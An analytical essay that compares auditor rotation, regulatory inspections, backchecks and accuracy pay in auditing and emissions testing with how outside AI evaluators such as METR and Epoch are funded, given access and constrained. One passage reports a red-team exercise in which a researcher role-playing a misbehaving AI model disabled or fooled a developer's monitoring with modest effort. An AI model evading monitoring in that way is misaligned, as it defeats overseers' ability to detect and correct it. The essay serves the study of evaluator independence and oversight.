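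De Jong and colleagues also looked for seven signs of a strict auditor in companies' annual reports. Only one was related to the change of auditor. In an auditor's last year, the odds that the company issued a profit warning or wrote down an asset were about a third of those in an ordinary year. This is weak evidence that departing auditors had stopped trying, because the estimate for a new auditor's first year was almost identical and only just missed statistical significance. One positive result among so many comparisons could also easily be chance.

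The researchers also surveyed auditors, companies, investors and regulators. About two-thirds wanted a maximum term, but 57% thought errors were more likely in a first-year audit, while 18% disagreed. Respondents were almost evenly split on whether the EU rules improved audits. The reform had also aimed to help smaller audit firms, but the four largest still dominated the market. *Auditor rotation* (Cameran and Pettinicchio, 2026), a more recent review of research on compulsory rotation, concludes that firm rotation has had limited or negative effects on audit quality and that partner rotation may strike a better balance.

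### Why the US stopped at partners

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 required companies' lead audit partners to rotate and asked GAO to study rotating the audit firms themselves. Around 79% of the larger audit firms and Fortune 1000 companies said that a change of firm would raise the risk of a failed audit in the early years. Nearly all of the audit firms expected the first year to cost them over 20% more than later ones. Adding the company's own costs, GAO calculated that a change could cost between 43% and 128% of the annual audit fee. Audit fees at the large companies it checked averaged 0.04% of operating expenses, so for a company that spends $1 billion a year, even the highest estimate comes to about $500,000, and only in the year of the change.

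The firms and companies that responded would have borne these costs, and the firms would also have lost long-standing clients. However, most of the investors, regulators and consumer advocates GAO interviewed took a similar view. GAO recommended waiting to see how well the Act's other reforms worked.

In August 2011 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the regulator that the Act had created, asked for comments on audit firm rotation. Its chairman, James Doty, presented rotation in *Issuance of a Concept Release on Auditor Independence and Audit Firm Rotation* (2011) as a way to counter the conflict that arises when the client pays the auditor. The PCAOB's paper included the argument that Arthur Andersen would have had a very different relationship with Enron in 1996 if Andersen had known that a rival would take over in 1997.

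Opponents of mandatory rotation made their case in a House debate in July 2013, printed in the Congressional Record as *Audit Integrity and Job Protection Act* (2013). Robert Hurt, a Republican, said that more than 90% of over 700 comments had opposed it. Maxine Waters, a Democrat, doubted that rotation would make auditors more independent and expected several years of weaker audits after each change. Gregory Meeks, also a Democrat, argued that partner rotation already provided a fresh view, and that companies in some industries had at most one or two credible firms to switch to. The House voted 321 to 62 to forbid the PCAOB from requiring firm rotation, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The Senate did not pass the bill, but in early 2014 Doty said that the board was no longer pursuing the project, as the law firm WilmerHale reported in *PCAOB Ends Mandatory Rotation Project*.

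Partner rotation may weaken a friendship between auditor and client, but it does not really answer Doty's argument, because the new partner works for the same firm and inherits the same fee. The shortage of alternative firms is a better objection. When GAO reported, four firms audited the companies that made 99% of US public company sales, and a company that buys consulting from one of them may not be able to hire it as auditor. Gietzmann and Sen (2002) concluded from a theoretical model that firm rotation is worth its cost only in small markets where a few clients matter a great deal to each auditor. Those markets often have the fewest possible successors. AI evaluation has both features, since there are only a handful of leading developers and not many qualified evaluators.

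### Inspectors who return to a factory

Clothing and toy brands send inspectors to their suppliers to look for violations such as locked fire exits, child labour and unpaid wages. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 of these inspections at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried out all of them between 2004 and 2009, so the study is about changing the individual inspectors, not the auditing firm.

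The researchers compared inspections of the same factory at different times. They adjusted for how many times the company had inspected it before, because factories tend to fix problems after inspectors find them. Teams that included someone who had been to the factory before recorded 4% fewer violations, or 6.2 instead of the average of 6.5.

Teams with more training and experience recorded more violations. Each additional course that a team's best-trained member had taken went with 0.14 more violations, or about one more for every seven courses. Longer service at the company also went with more violations, though each extra year made less difference. So a brand that replaces returning inspectors with poorly trained newcomers could easily lose more than it gains.

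The number of violations recorded differed more with who paid for the inspection than with whether it was a return visit. Inspectors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did. Brands nearly always decided who would pay, and factories apparently seldom chose the inspectors, so the result is unusual evidence that payment may matter even when the client doesn't choose the inspector.

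All of these results are correlations. The company assigned inspectors mainly by language and availability, which makes it less likely that it sent returning inspectors to the better factories, but the assignment was not random. Nobody repeated the inspections to check them, so it is unclear whether returning inspectors overlooked real violations or newcomers recorded trivial ones that a more knowledgeable colleague would have let pass. Short and colleagues recommend regular rotation of staff. With so small an effect, this seems reasonable only because changing the inspector is easy when the firm stays the same.

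### When the client picks the successor

A client that reaches the tenure limit with one lenient assessor can still look for another. Under the EU's default terms, a company can alternate between two lenient audit firms, hiring each for ten years at a time, because the ban on rehiring a firm lasts only four years. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false passes.

Rotation reduces the value of one client's goodwill, but it also puts more work up for competition, which makes a reputation for leniency more valuable. If 60 clients each keep an assessor for 20 years, about three look for a new one each year. With a six-year limit, ten do. An assessor in its final year gains nothing by pleasing its current client, but it will soon bid for others, and they may prefer one that has not just embarrassed a similar company.

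Retendering has the same weakness, and because the current assessor can also bid, it has a particular reason to please the client in the year before the tender. The outgoing assessor has much less reason to worry about its reputation among clients if someone else chooses its successor and assigns its next job, as South Korea's regulator does for three years in every nine. The successor can then also criticise the old files without risking its own appointment.

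## Repeat checks, and rewards and penalties for accuracy

A backcheck tests an assessor's work deliberately, whereas a new auditor who finds an old error in the files does so almost by accident. It works best when somebody with no stake in the answer measures the same thing as the assessor, soon enough that it can't have changed much. The assessor and the client shouldn't know in advance which results will be checked, and the assessor has to lose something if the result is bad. Most other checks fail to meet at least one of these conditions, but the Gujarat backchecks met them all once the researchers began to pay auditors for accuracy.

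### How many reports to check

In the inequality for when shading pays, the chance of detection, d, depends on the share of reports that somebody checks, q, and on the chance that a check exposes a shaded report, s. For shading not to pay, q must be at least

(a − b) × V ÷ (s × L)

In the earlier example, leniency was worth $200,000 to the assessor. The table shows what share of reports somebody would then have to check.

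| Loss if caught | Every check exposes shading | Half of checks do |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 40% | 80% |
| $1 million | 20% | 40% |
| $4 million | 5% | 10% |
| $10 million | 2% | 4% |

Threatening a fine costs less than checking reports, but limited liability restricts how far large fines can replace checks, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a regulator checks one report in 50 and fines anyone it catches $10 million. If an assessor has only $500,000 to lose, that fine deters it no more than a $500,000 one, and the result is the same as in the first row of the table. A start-up with one big client and savings of $150,000 might find shading worthwhile even if somebody checked every report, unless it would also lose that client if caught.

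A regulator can increase the loss by licensing the individuals who do the assessments, so that they risk their careers if they are lenient, or by requiring a deposit from assessors, though a large deposit would keep small firms out. It can also reduce the gain from leniency by assigning assessors at random. Suppose this meant that leniency raised an assessor's chance of future work by 4 percentage points instead of 40. Leniency would then be worth $20,000, and reliable checks on 4% of reports would deter an assessor with $500,000 to lose.

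### California's roadside tests

California still runs the kind of roadside tests that Hubbard compared with garages' results. Highway patrol officers pick passing cars at random, and staff from the state's Bureau of Automotive Repair test them on the spot. The Bureau's *Smog Check Performance Report* (2026) covers 25,273 cars from model year 2000 or later that had been through the official test, called Smog Check, within the previous year. About 14% failed at the roadside, the same share as in the survey two years before. Among the 125 cars that had failed the official test before passing it, 65% failed again at the roadside, compared with 30% in the earlier survey. The Bureau attributes this increase to the small sample, but it seems too large to be due to chance alone.

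Only about 7% of newer cars fail the official test. If the roadside figures are right, about 1.5 million more cars should have failed over the two years. Many garages offer a free or cheap trial test so that owners can repair a car before the official one, and the Bureau estimates that this explains three percentage points of the gap between the roadside and official failure rates. It attributes another two points to differences in the cars' age, mileage and location and to incomplete self-checks, and concludes that fraud accounts for at most about five percentage points.

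That estimate is shaky. It assumes a total gap of ten points, but the same appendix puts the two failure rates at 7% and about 15%, a gap of about eight points, which would leave only three for fraud. Even those may include cars that broke down after an honest pass. The estimate could also be too low, because nearly 40% of the drivers the officers stopped refused the voluntary test. Their cars were almost three years older on average and were more likely to have last passed at a garage that lost its licence or had it suspended (5.8% compared with 3.5%). Drivers who suspect their car would fail have an obvious reason to refuse, though the Bureau thinks the refusals make little difference.

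The state tested about 35,000 cars at the roadside in two years, or roughly four for each of its more than 8,000 garages. That is far too few to rate individual garages, so it instead looks at how each garage's cars do in their next official test, usually two years later. The Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Best practices for improving STAR scores* explains that this "follow-up pass rate" runs from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 means the garage's cars pass more often next time than similar cars do. If a garage passes cars that should have failed, many of them will fail their next test and lower its score.

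The scores affect how much work a garage gets. Cars that are especially likely to fail must go to a garage in the state's STAR programme, and STAR garages carry out 83% of all tests. According to the Bureau of Automotive Repair's *STAR Certification*, a garage generally needs inspectors with scores of at least 0.40 to join, and the Bureau can suspend a member garage for keeping an inspector who scores below 0.10. Fraud carries heavier penalties. Between 2016 and 2025, the Bureau filed 1,534 cases based on test data alone, and 1,356 licences were revoked.

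The roadside tests provide a check on these ratings. Cars from garages that scored 0.9 or more failed at the roadside less often than cars from low-scoring garages, so the score is some evidence of accuracy. STAR membership is much weaker evidence. Reviewers from the University of California, Riverside found that the average score was 0.479 for STAR garages and 0.477 for the rest.

A larger problem is that the follow-up test usually takes place at a private garage, again chosen by the driver, which may be just as lenient as the first. It may even be the same garage, since the definition of the score in the California Code of Regulations' *Section 3340.1* does not exclude cars that come back. Hubbard found that drivers usually return to a garage that passed their car. A garage that passes the same dirty car twice would then get credit for the second false pass. A 2009 evaluation for the state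 recommended testing cars immediately after they pass, by the roadside or at the garage. That would be much closer to a real backcheck but would cost more than reusing a test that drivers must pay for anyway.

### Inspecting the auditors

The PCAOB annually inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients, and inspects smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors read the auditor's files and judge whether the auditor had collected enough evidence to support its opinion, but they don't redo the audit. An auditor can therefore pass or fail an inspection whether or not the client's accounts were correct.

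Inspections may still make auditors more careful, but this is hard to show in the US, where every auditor of a listed company faces them. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, studied foreign companies listed in the US, because only some governments let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries. Auditors open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might not survive and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups of auditors had looked alike before inspections began, so the difference is unlikely to be explained by better auditors in the countries that allowed inspections. However, the countries that kept inspectors out may have differed in other ways after inspections began.

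DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that when PCAOB inspectors identified more deficiencies at a US audit firm, the firm went on to issue more adverse opinions on its clients' internal controls, and its fees rose. Internal controls are the procedures meant to keep errors out of the accounts. Auditors had been giving clean opinions on these controls to companies whose accounts turned out to be wrong, and in 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to look harder at how auditors assessed them.

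DeFond and Lennox found that auditors issued the extra adverse opinions to clients that deserved them. Auditors trying to avoid criticism could instead have condemned every client, which would have made their reports stricter but no more accurate. Earlier research mostly did not find that inspections improved US audits, and it found little sign that clients left an auditor after a bad inspection. If clients rarely left, the pressure on auditors probably came from the regulator's penalties and damage to their own careers rather than from lost business.

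An inspection can also improve work that the inspectors never look at. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality for non-US-listed foreign clients?*, studied foreign auditors' work for companies not listed in the US, which the PCAOB does not oversee. This work improved after an auditor's first inspection, by more than it had under the threat of inspection alone. Perhaps the inspectors' criticisms led firms to change their general methods, since fear alone would not have had this effect on work the inspectors don't check.

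### Who inspects the inspector?

The most recent PCAOB results are either very good news or a warning. The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 26% of the Big Four audits it examined in its 2023 inspections, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young, the share fell from 37% to 5% in two years. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, treats the decline as meaningful progress.

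The CLS Blue Sky Blog post *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that the PCAOB may have changed more than the auditors did. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, has since replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget and staff. Audit firms can contest draft findings in private before the board publishes them, and this year's reports came out months later than last year's. The post acknowledges that its explanation is speculation, because the law keeps the drafts and the firms' objections confidential.

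The post puts the odds of the last fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000, but that figure holds only if inspectors picked audits the same way in both years. In June 2026 the PCAOB's chairman described its sample as non-statistical (*PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*). If inspectors chose easier audits in 2025, the rate could have fallen without better auditing or any pressure from above. A regulator that wants to compare years needs to draw at least part of its sample at random.

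In the same speech, Logothetis proposed that inspections focus on firms' quality control systems and use individual audits mainly to see how those systems work in practice. This could be efficient because a weak system can spoil many audits, but it could also reward firms for well-written procedures if inspectors look at too few audits to know whether anyone follows them. Days later, the board proposed dropping a rule that would have made the largest auditors hire an outside expert to evaluate these systems, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

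The PCAOB is set to continue operating. It has approved a $350 million budget for 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*) and set up five specialist enforcement units (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). But outsiders cannot currently tell whether the audits have improved.

### When the date of the check leaks

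The accounting firm KPMG used leaked lists of planned PCAOB inspections to do well in them without improving most of its audits. In 2015, after poor results, it hired a PCAOB employee who brought a list of the KPMG audits that the regulator planned to inspect. Over the next two years, KPMG staff got more lists from people still at the PCAOB. Senior partners arranged extra reviews of the listed audits so that colleagues could fix the files before the inspectors saw them. The scheme ended in 2017 after someone inside KPMG reported it. The firm dismissed those involved, and in 2019 it paid the SEC a $50 million penalty.

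A leak like this makes a small sample almost useless. If a regulator inspects 50 audits out of 1,000 and the firm knows which, the firm can improve those 50, leave the other 950 as they were, and appear to the regulator to have improved a great deal. The case shows how much an assessor may be willing to risk for a list of the files to be checked, though one case can't show how common leaks are. It also shows that a checker who hopes to work for the assessor is not really independent of it. A regulator can reduce the danger by choosing the sample after the assessor has finalised its files, and by telling as few people as possible.

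If the schedule of checks is public, people can prepare for them without a leak. Many US air-quality monitors take a reading only once every six days, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) compared the air around these monitors on days with and without a reading, using satellite data as a second measurement that nobody on the ground could plan around. The air was dirtier when the monitors were off. The difference was small on average but larger when a city was at risk of breaking the federal limit. Cities were also more likely to issue air-quality warnings, which ask people to drive less, on days when the monitors were running. Local governments may therefore have helped to keep the readings low.

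Advance notice of a check does less harm when people can't temporarily change what it will find. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Some villages, chosen at random, learned before construction that government auditors would certainly examine the project, instead of the usual chance of about 4%. Their leaders couldn't make a finished road thicker just for the audit. To measure theft, Olken had engineers dig samples from the finished roads and estimate what they should have cost, then compared this with what the villages claimed to have spent. The certainty of an audit cut missing spending by about eight percentage points.

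### More inspections, little less pollution

Audits that were certain to happen reduced theft in Indonesia, but extra inspections of plants in Gujarat only slightly increased compliance with pollution law. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) gives the full results of the Gujarat inspection study, whose early results appeared alongside the same team's audit experiment. The researchers doubled the rate of government inspections at a random group of plants and required the regulator to choose the extra visits by lot.

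The researchers think that the lottery was part of the reason. When the regulator's staff chose which plants to inspect, they concentrated on those they suspected of being the dirtiest, visiting some many times a year and others hardly at all. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters. Using a model fitted to the experiment, the researchers estimated that inspections the regulator targeted cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The factor of three depends on the model, but the result is consistent with the regulator's mild treatment of plants only slightly over the limit.

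More checking helps only if it reaches those who have something to lose, at a time when they can't prepare for it. The extra inspections in Gujarat raised d in the inequality mostly for plants whose L was close to zero. An Indonesian village leader had more to lose, since the auditors could refer a case for prosecution and the village would hear their findings at a public meeting. American cities risk costly federal restrictions if they exceed the pollution limit, but the monitors could not detect pollution on five days out of six.

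A regulator should probably still choose most backchecks at random and keep some for reports that look wrong. Experience helped the Gujarat inspectors find the worst polluters, but a backcheck is also meant to measure how accurate an assessor is, and a sample made up only of suspicious cases would make every assessor look bad.

### How accuracy pay goes wrong

Rewarding assessors for matching a backcheck can teach them to predict its result. In New York, about 7% of cars fail their emissions test. If that is the true share of bad cars, an inspector who passes every car without looking will agree with a perfect backcheck 93% of the time. An honest inspector who makes a mistake on 5% of cars will agree 95% of the time, a gain of two points for far more work. If the regulator instead counts how many of the bad cars each inspector catches, the one who passes every car catches none and the honest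 one catches 95%. Similarly, an AI evaluator could expect to come close to a backcheck by repeating a score the developer had already published.

Assessors may also obtain the answers. The second part of the SEC's case against KPMG concerned auditors who had shared the answers to internal training exams. Some had also altered the web link to an exam to lower the mark they needed to pass.

The assessor and the checker may also collude. They may meet often, and once the assessor's pay depends on the checker's findings, the assessor has a reason to bribe the checker to overlook errors. Changing the checkers at random makes collusion harder, but a regulator can avoid relying on them altogether by planting cases to which it already knows the answer. California sends undercover cars with deliberate defects to its garages. If a garage passes one, the regulator knows the result is wrong without a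 second inspection. The method works only if the assessor can't recognise the planted case, and a convincing fictitious company is harder to create than a defective car.

Paying for accuracy can also draw effort away from work that the pay doesn't cover. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in a 1991 theoretical paper that if an employer can measure only some parts of a job, strong rewards for those parts can make the overall result worse. California's roadside tests usually skip the visual inspection, which catches missing or altered parts, so a garage paid to match the roadside results would have little reason to look for them. Similarly, when theft became riskier in the villages Olken studied, project leaders gave more of the paid work to their relatives, which the auditors were less likely to object to.

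In interviews that DeFond and Lennox cite, auditors make the related complaint that many of the deficiencies PCAOB inspectors find are differences of professional judgement, not failed audits. The PCAOB denies this and says it reports a deficiency only when evidence is missing. If the auditors are even partly right, a bonus for clean inspections would encourage them to add unnecessary paperwork to their files and agree with the inspector's opinions.

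Finally, some honest assessors will get bad scores through bad luck. Suppose that an honest assessor's results differ from the backcheck 10% of the time, because the thing measured has changed or the checker has made a mistake, and that a careless assessor's differ 30% of the time. If the regulator checks ten reports from each assessor and punishes anyone with three or more mismatches, it will punish 62% of the careless assessors and 7% of the honest ones. If it checks 40 reports from each and punishes anyone with eight or more mismatches, it will punish 94% of the careless and 4% of the honest. If the penalty is the loss of a licence, even a 4% risk may be enough to make good people choose another career, or at least avoid clients whose results are hard to reproduce.

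California adjusts each garage's score for the age, mileage and type of the cars it tests, so that a garage isn't penalized for accepting old ones, and gives no score to garages with too few tests. The Bureau of Automotive Repair's report cards also mark results that are outside the allowed range but rest on too little data to be statistically valid. Paying assessors by rank, as in Gujarat, offers no such protection, because a quarter of them will always be in the bottom quarter even if all are accurate.

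A regulator can also treat a bad score as a reason to check again. If it punished only assessors who failed two separate rounds of ten checks, it would punish about 0.5% of honest assessors instead of 7%, but it would catch only 38% of careless ones instead of 62%. The choice depends on whether a false pass or a wrongly punished assessor does more harm.

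## How outside AI evaluators are paid, chosen and bound today

Backchecks and paying for accuracy work only if someone other than the client arranges the assessment. In AI, the developer usually decides whether an assessment happens. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), outside evaluations typically happen when a leading developer agrees to one or commissions and pays for one. In both cases the developer controls the terms, and few laws yet require it to give outside evaluators access.

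Under its written safety policy, OpenAI decided when to involve outside evaluators. If it thought a release needed deeper testing, it would work with third parties "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such policies, gave OpenAI a score of 25% on whether third parties repeat its evaluations.

### Taxpayers, donors and developers

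Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The UK institute's purpose is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe the leading systems are, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It therefore works for a government that reads its results and doesn't rely on developers' fees, but it needs a developer's cooperation to test a model before release.

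Some government institutes can do much less than others. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined three joint tests by an international network of ten institutes. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks and translated test data, but there is no record that it ran a model. Adan and colleagues also studied 12 African evaluation projects, and found that none of those that designed the tests without controlling the computing power, funding and model access were more than partly independent. This follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests. Still, an institute that must ask others to run a model can't easily follow up a surprising result.

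Donors pay for much of the other work. METR, a US non-profit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, relies on a range of independent donors and refuses gifts from employees of leading AI developers. In a hostile essay, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says METR also refuses cash from the developers themselves but accepts free tokens, the units in which developers sell use of their models. Gyges argues that tokens worth millions of dollars are hardly different from money.

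The free tokens METR uses to test a developer's own model don't pay anyone's salary, and METR would otherwise have to buy them from the company it was examining. But free tokens that METR uses for other research save it money. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but a developer's credits as only partly under its control, because the developer can withdraw them.

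Epoch AI, a research institute that tests AI models' mathematical and other abilities, takes money from both donors and developers. Its *Funders* page lists about $47.8 million since 2022 from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. That is more than 95% of the donations with stated amounts. If Coefficient Giving were an audit client in the EU, its share would be far above the 15% threshold for dependence on one client.

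A donor may prefer one answer to another, even though it is not a client. Gyges points out that Coefficient Giving's main funders have invested in Anthropic, and that its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works there. METR received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR, but admits to having no proof. Such connections can show that a funder has an interest in the result, but not that anyone acted on that interest.

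An article in Tech Policy Press argues that philanthropic funding is too unpredictable and too small for the work needed. It proposes that the leading developers pay into a central AI Assessment Fund.

Epoch has also worked under contract for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants. Before accepting a project, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. The page gives no amounts for these contracts, so readers can't work out how much of Epoch's income comes from companies whose models it tests. Epoch also keeps some of its savings in AI and semiconductor stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio.

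Other evaluators have different ties to developers. Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, has evaluated OpenAI's models and also done joint research with the company on reducing that behaviour. Anthropic's evaluators include SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting company Accenture, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Fees for evaluating one developer could only be a tiny share of Accenture's income. But in December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership to help businesses adopt Anthropic's models, so a harsh report could hurt a product that Accenture helps to sell. Rating agencies in India gave better ratings to issuers that bought other services from them, and a sales partnership could create the same kind of pressure.

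### Individual red-teamers

Developers also hire individual red-teamers on short contracts, and pay bounties to people who break a model's safeguards. Contractors earn the same fee whatever they find, but may have an incentive to be lenient if they hope for another contract. Bounty hunters are paid only for finding a failure, so they have no incentive to be lenient and some incentive to exaggerate. The developer usually decides whether a claim earns the bounty.

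A bounty is a poor way to learn that a model is safe. Suppose it pays $10,000 and a red-teamer expects a week's work to succeed one time in 10, so the week is worth $1,000 on average. If the developer improves the safeguards and the chance falls to one in 50, the week is worth $200, and many people will do something else. The developer then receives fewer reports, partly because the model is harder to break and partly because fewer people are trying.

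### Who runs and funds the evaluations

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), provides the best available count of evaluators and their funders. It covers 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and risks. The paper traces every evaluation cited in the cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders.

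Of 519 evaluations mapped, 68% were internal, leaving about 166 for everyone else, or roughly two per card. The same outside evaluators appear at several developers, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate. Most of the funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, a concentration significantly greater than chance would produce. A shortage of interested donors could explain this without anyone seeking influence.

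The mapping can include only funding that evaluators and funders disclose, so it probably misses some payments from developers. Developers also write the system cards, so the count would miss any outside evaluation they preferred not to cite. It also counts a month of testing the same as an afternoon's benchmark run. The 68% is therefore a reasonable description of what developers report about their testing, but a much rougher guide to how much outsiders influence release decisions.

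Disclosure could be much better with little extra effort. *Audit Cards* (2025), which surveyed 24 evaluation reports on leading systems, proposes a checklist for such reports. The checklist includes who the evaluator was, what resources and access they had, and how the work was reviewed.

### Access as a form of payment

Suppose a non-profit evaluator takes no fees and raises $10 million a year from donors, but would raise only $8 million if it lost access to one developer's models. That access is then worth $2 million a year to the evaluator, even though the developer pays it nothing. This $2 million is V in the inequality for when shading benefits an evaluator.

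METR's access to AI companies seems to matter to its fundraising. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, credits "unprecedented access" for its main achievement of the spring, a joint study of risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Gyges argues that METR's staff know Anthropic can end their access if they don't stay on good terms with it. But access also gives an evaluator more to criticise. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring with modest effort. The monitoring would almost certainly have caught the researcher if it had also covered the researcher's notes from planning the attacks.

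A developer can also affect the result by limiting what an evaluator can see and for how long. Outside evaluators typically get limited time, technical information and access to the model, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). These limits can make them miss or overestimate a dangerous ability. The EU's code of practice for developers calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't make clear what that means.

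Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. An evaluator with time for 50 independent attempts has a 64% chance of seeing at least one success, while one with time for 200 has a 98% chance. A developer that allows three days instead of two weeks may therefore get a more favorable report, even from an honest evaluator. The low audit fee in Gujarat had a similar effect.

### Shares, jobs and friends

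An evaluator's employees may have personal reasons not to offend a developer. An employee who owns shares in the developer, for example, could lose money if a bad report delayed a release. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Avoiding such dependence is harder when an evaluator works inside the company. Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

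Evaluators have drawn up their own minimum conditions. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), these cover access to models, pay that depends on results, and recusal of people with a conflict of interest.

A rule against owning shares doesn't prevent conflicts of interest over future jobs. Developers recruit from the same small group of specialists as evaluators do, and often pay more. Someone at an evaluator who hopes to join a developer next year has a reason to please that developer now, even if the evaluator itself is strictly independent. KPMG obtained its first list of planned inspections by hiring someone from the PCAOB, the regulator that inspects its audits. A waiting period between the two jobs would reduce this danger, but it would also make evaluation a less attractive career in a field that is short of people.

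Friendships between evaluators and AI company employees are even harder to regulate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges, who quotes this disclosure, thinks METR would have to recuse itself under the standards for financial auditors. That conclusion may be too strong for the organisation as a whole, but the research on unconscious bias gives some reason to worry about individual staff members.

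### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for its development and could see most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch's agreement with OpenAI prevented it from disclosing this publicly until December, when OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally promised not to train its models on the material. It later accepted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

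No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke the promise. But a developer that can see the questions could train a model on them, or choose whichever version of the model answers them best. If OpenAI had done either, Epoch could have marked every answer correctly and still reported a misleading score. A rule against evaluators shading their results would not have prevented that, because the problem was OpenAI's access to the questions.

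The secrecy did separate damage because anyone reading about FrontierMath in November 2024 would have assumed that no developer had seen it, and would have had no reason to ask about a set of problems withheld from OpenAI. Epoch has since committed to disclosing sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. Its funders page now lists OpenAI's role in developing FrontierMath and two more projects for OpenAI in 2026, including an audit of FrontierMath's data.

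### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In an August 2026 report on the risks from its models, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers didn't intend) from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

That October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

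METR's reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples made their review harsher, because they led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR tells readers this, but they can't check the examples to judge whether METR interpreted them correctly or was still too lenient.

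Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR reports changing none of its own conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments. This is good evidence that Anthropic will tolerate harsh criticism, at least when the evaluator agrees with its overall rating. It is weaker evidence that the veto had no effect, because reviewers who know about a veto may avoid writing anything that would provoke it. The public also sees only the reviews that a developer has approved.

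METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research and development (R&D). Jurkovic and colleagues had started work before 15 October, when Anthropic announced new terms that gave the METR team access much like an employee's. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material.

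METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The November team saw far more than the October reviewers, who read a single document and had nothing redacted, but it could show readers less than half of the evidence it found most important.

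This is a loss because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for developers to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. Cotra, who works with METR, accepted that trade secrets would make full openness impossible. Disclosures that help competitors build more powerful models could also be dangerous. However, Anthropic decides what counts as too sensitive, and a passage may be both commercially valuable and embarrassing.

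Redactions on this scale may not be typical. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the joint study of four developers, states that no company redacted anything important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes it.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the evidence

In its 2026 reviews of Anthropic's reports, METR has tended to agree with the company's conclusions about risk but criticise how it reached them. In May, METR (2026) examined the company's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its own staff, and its summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

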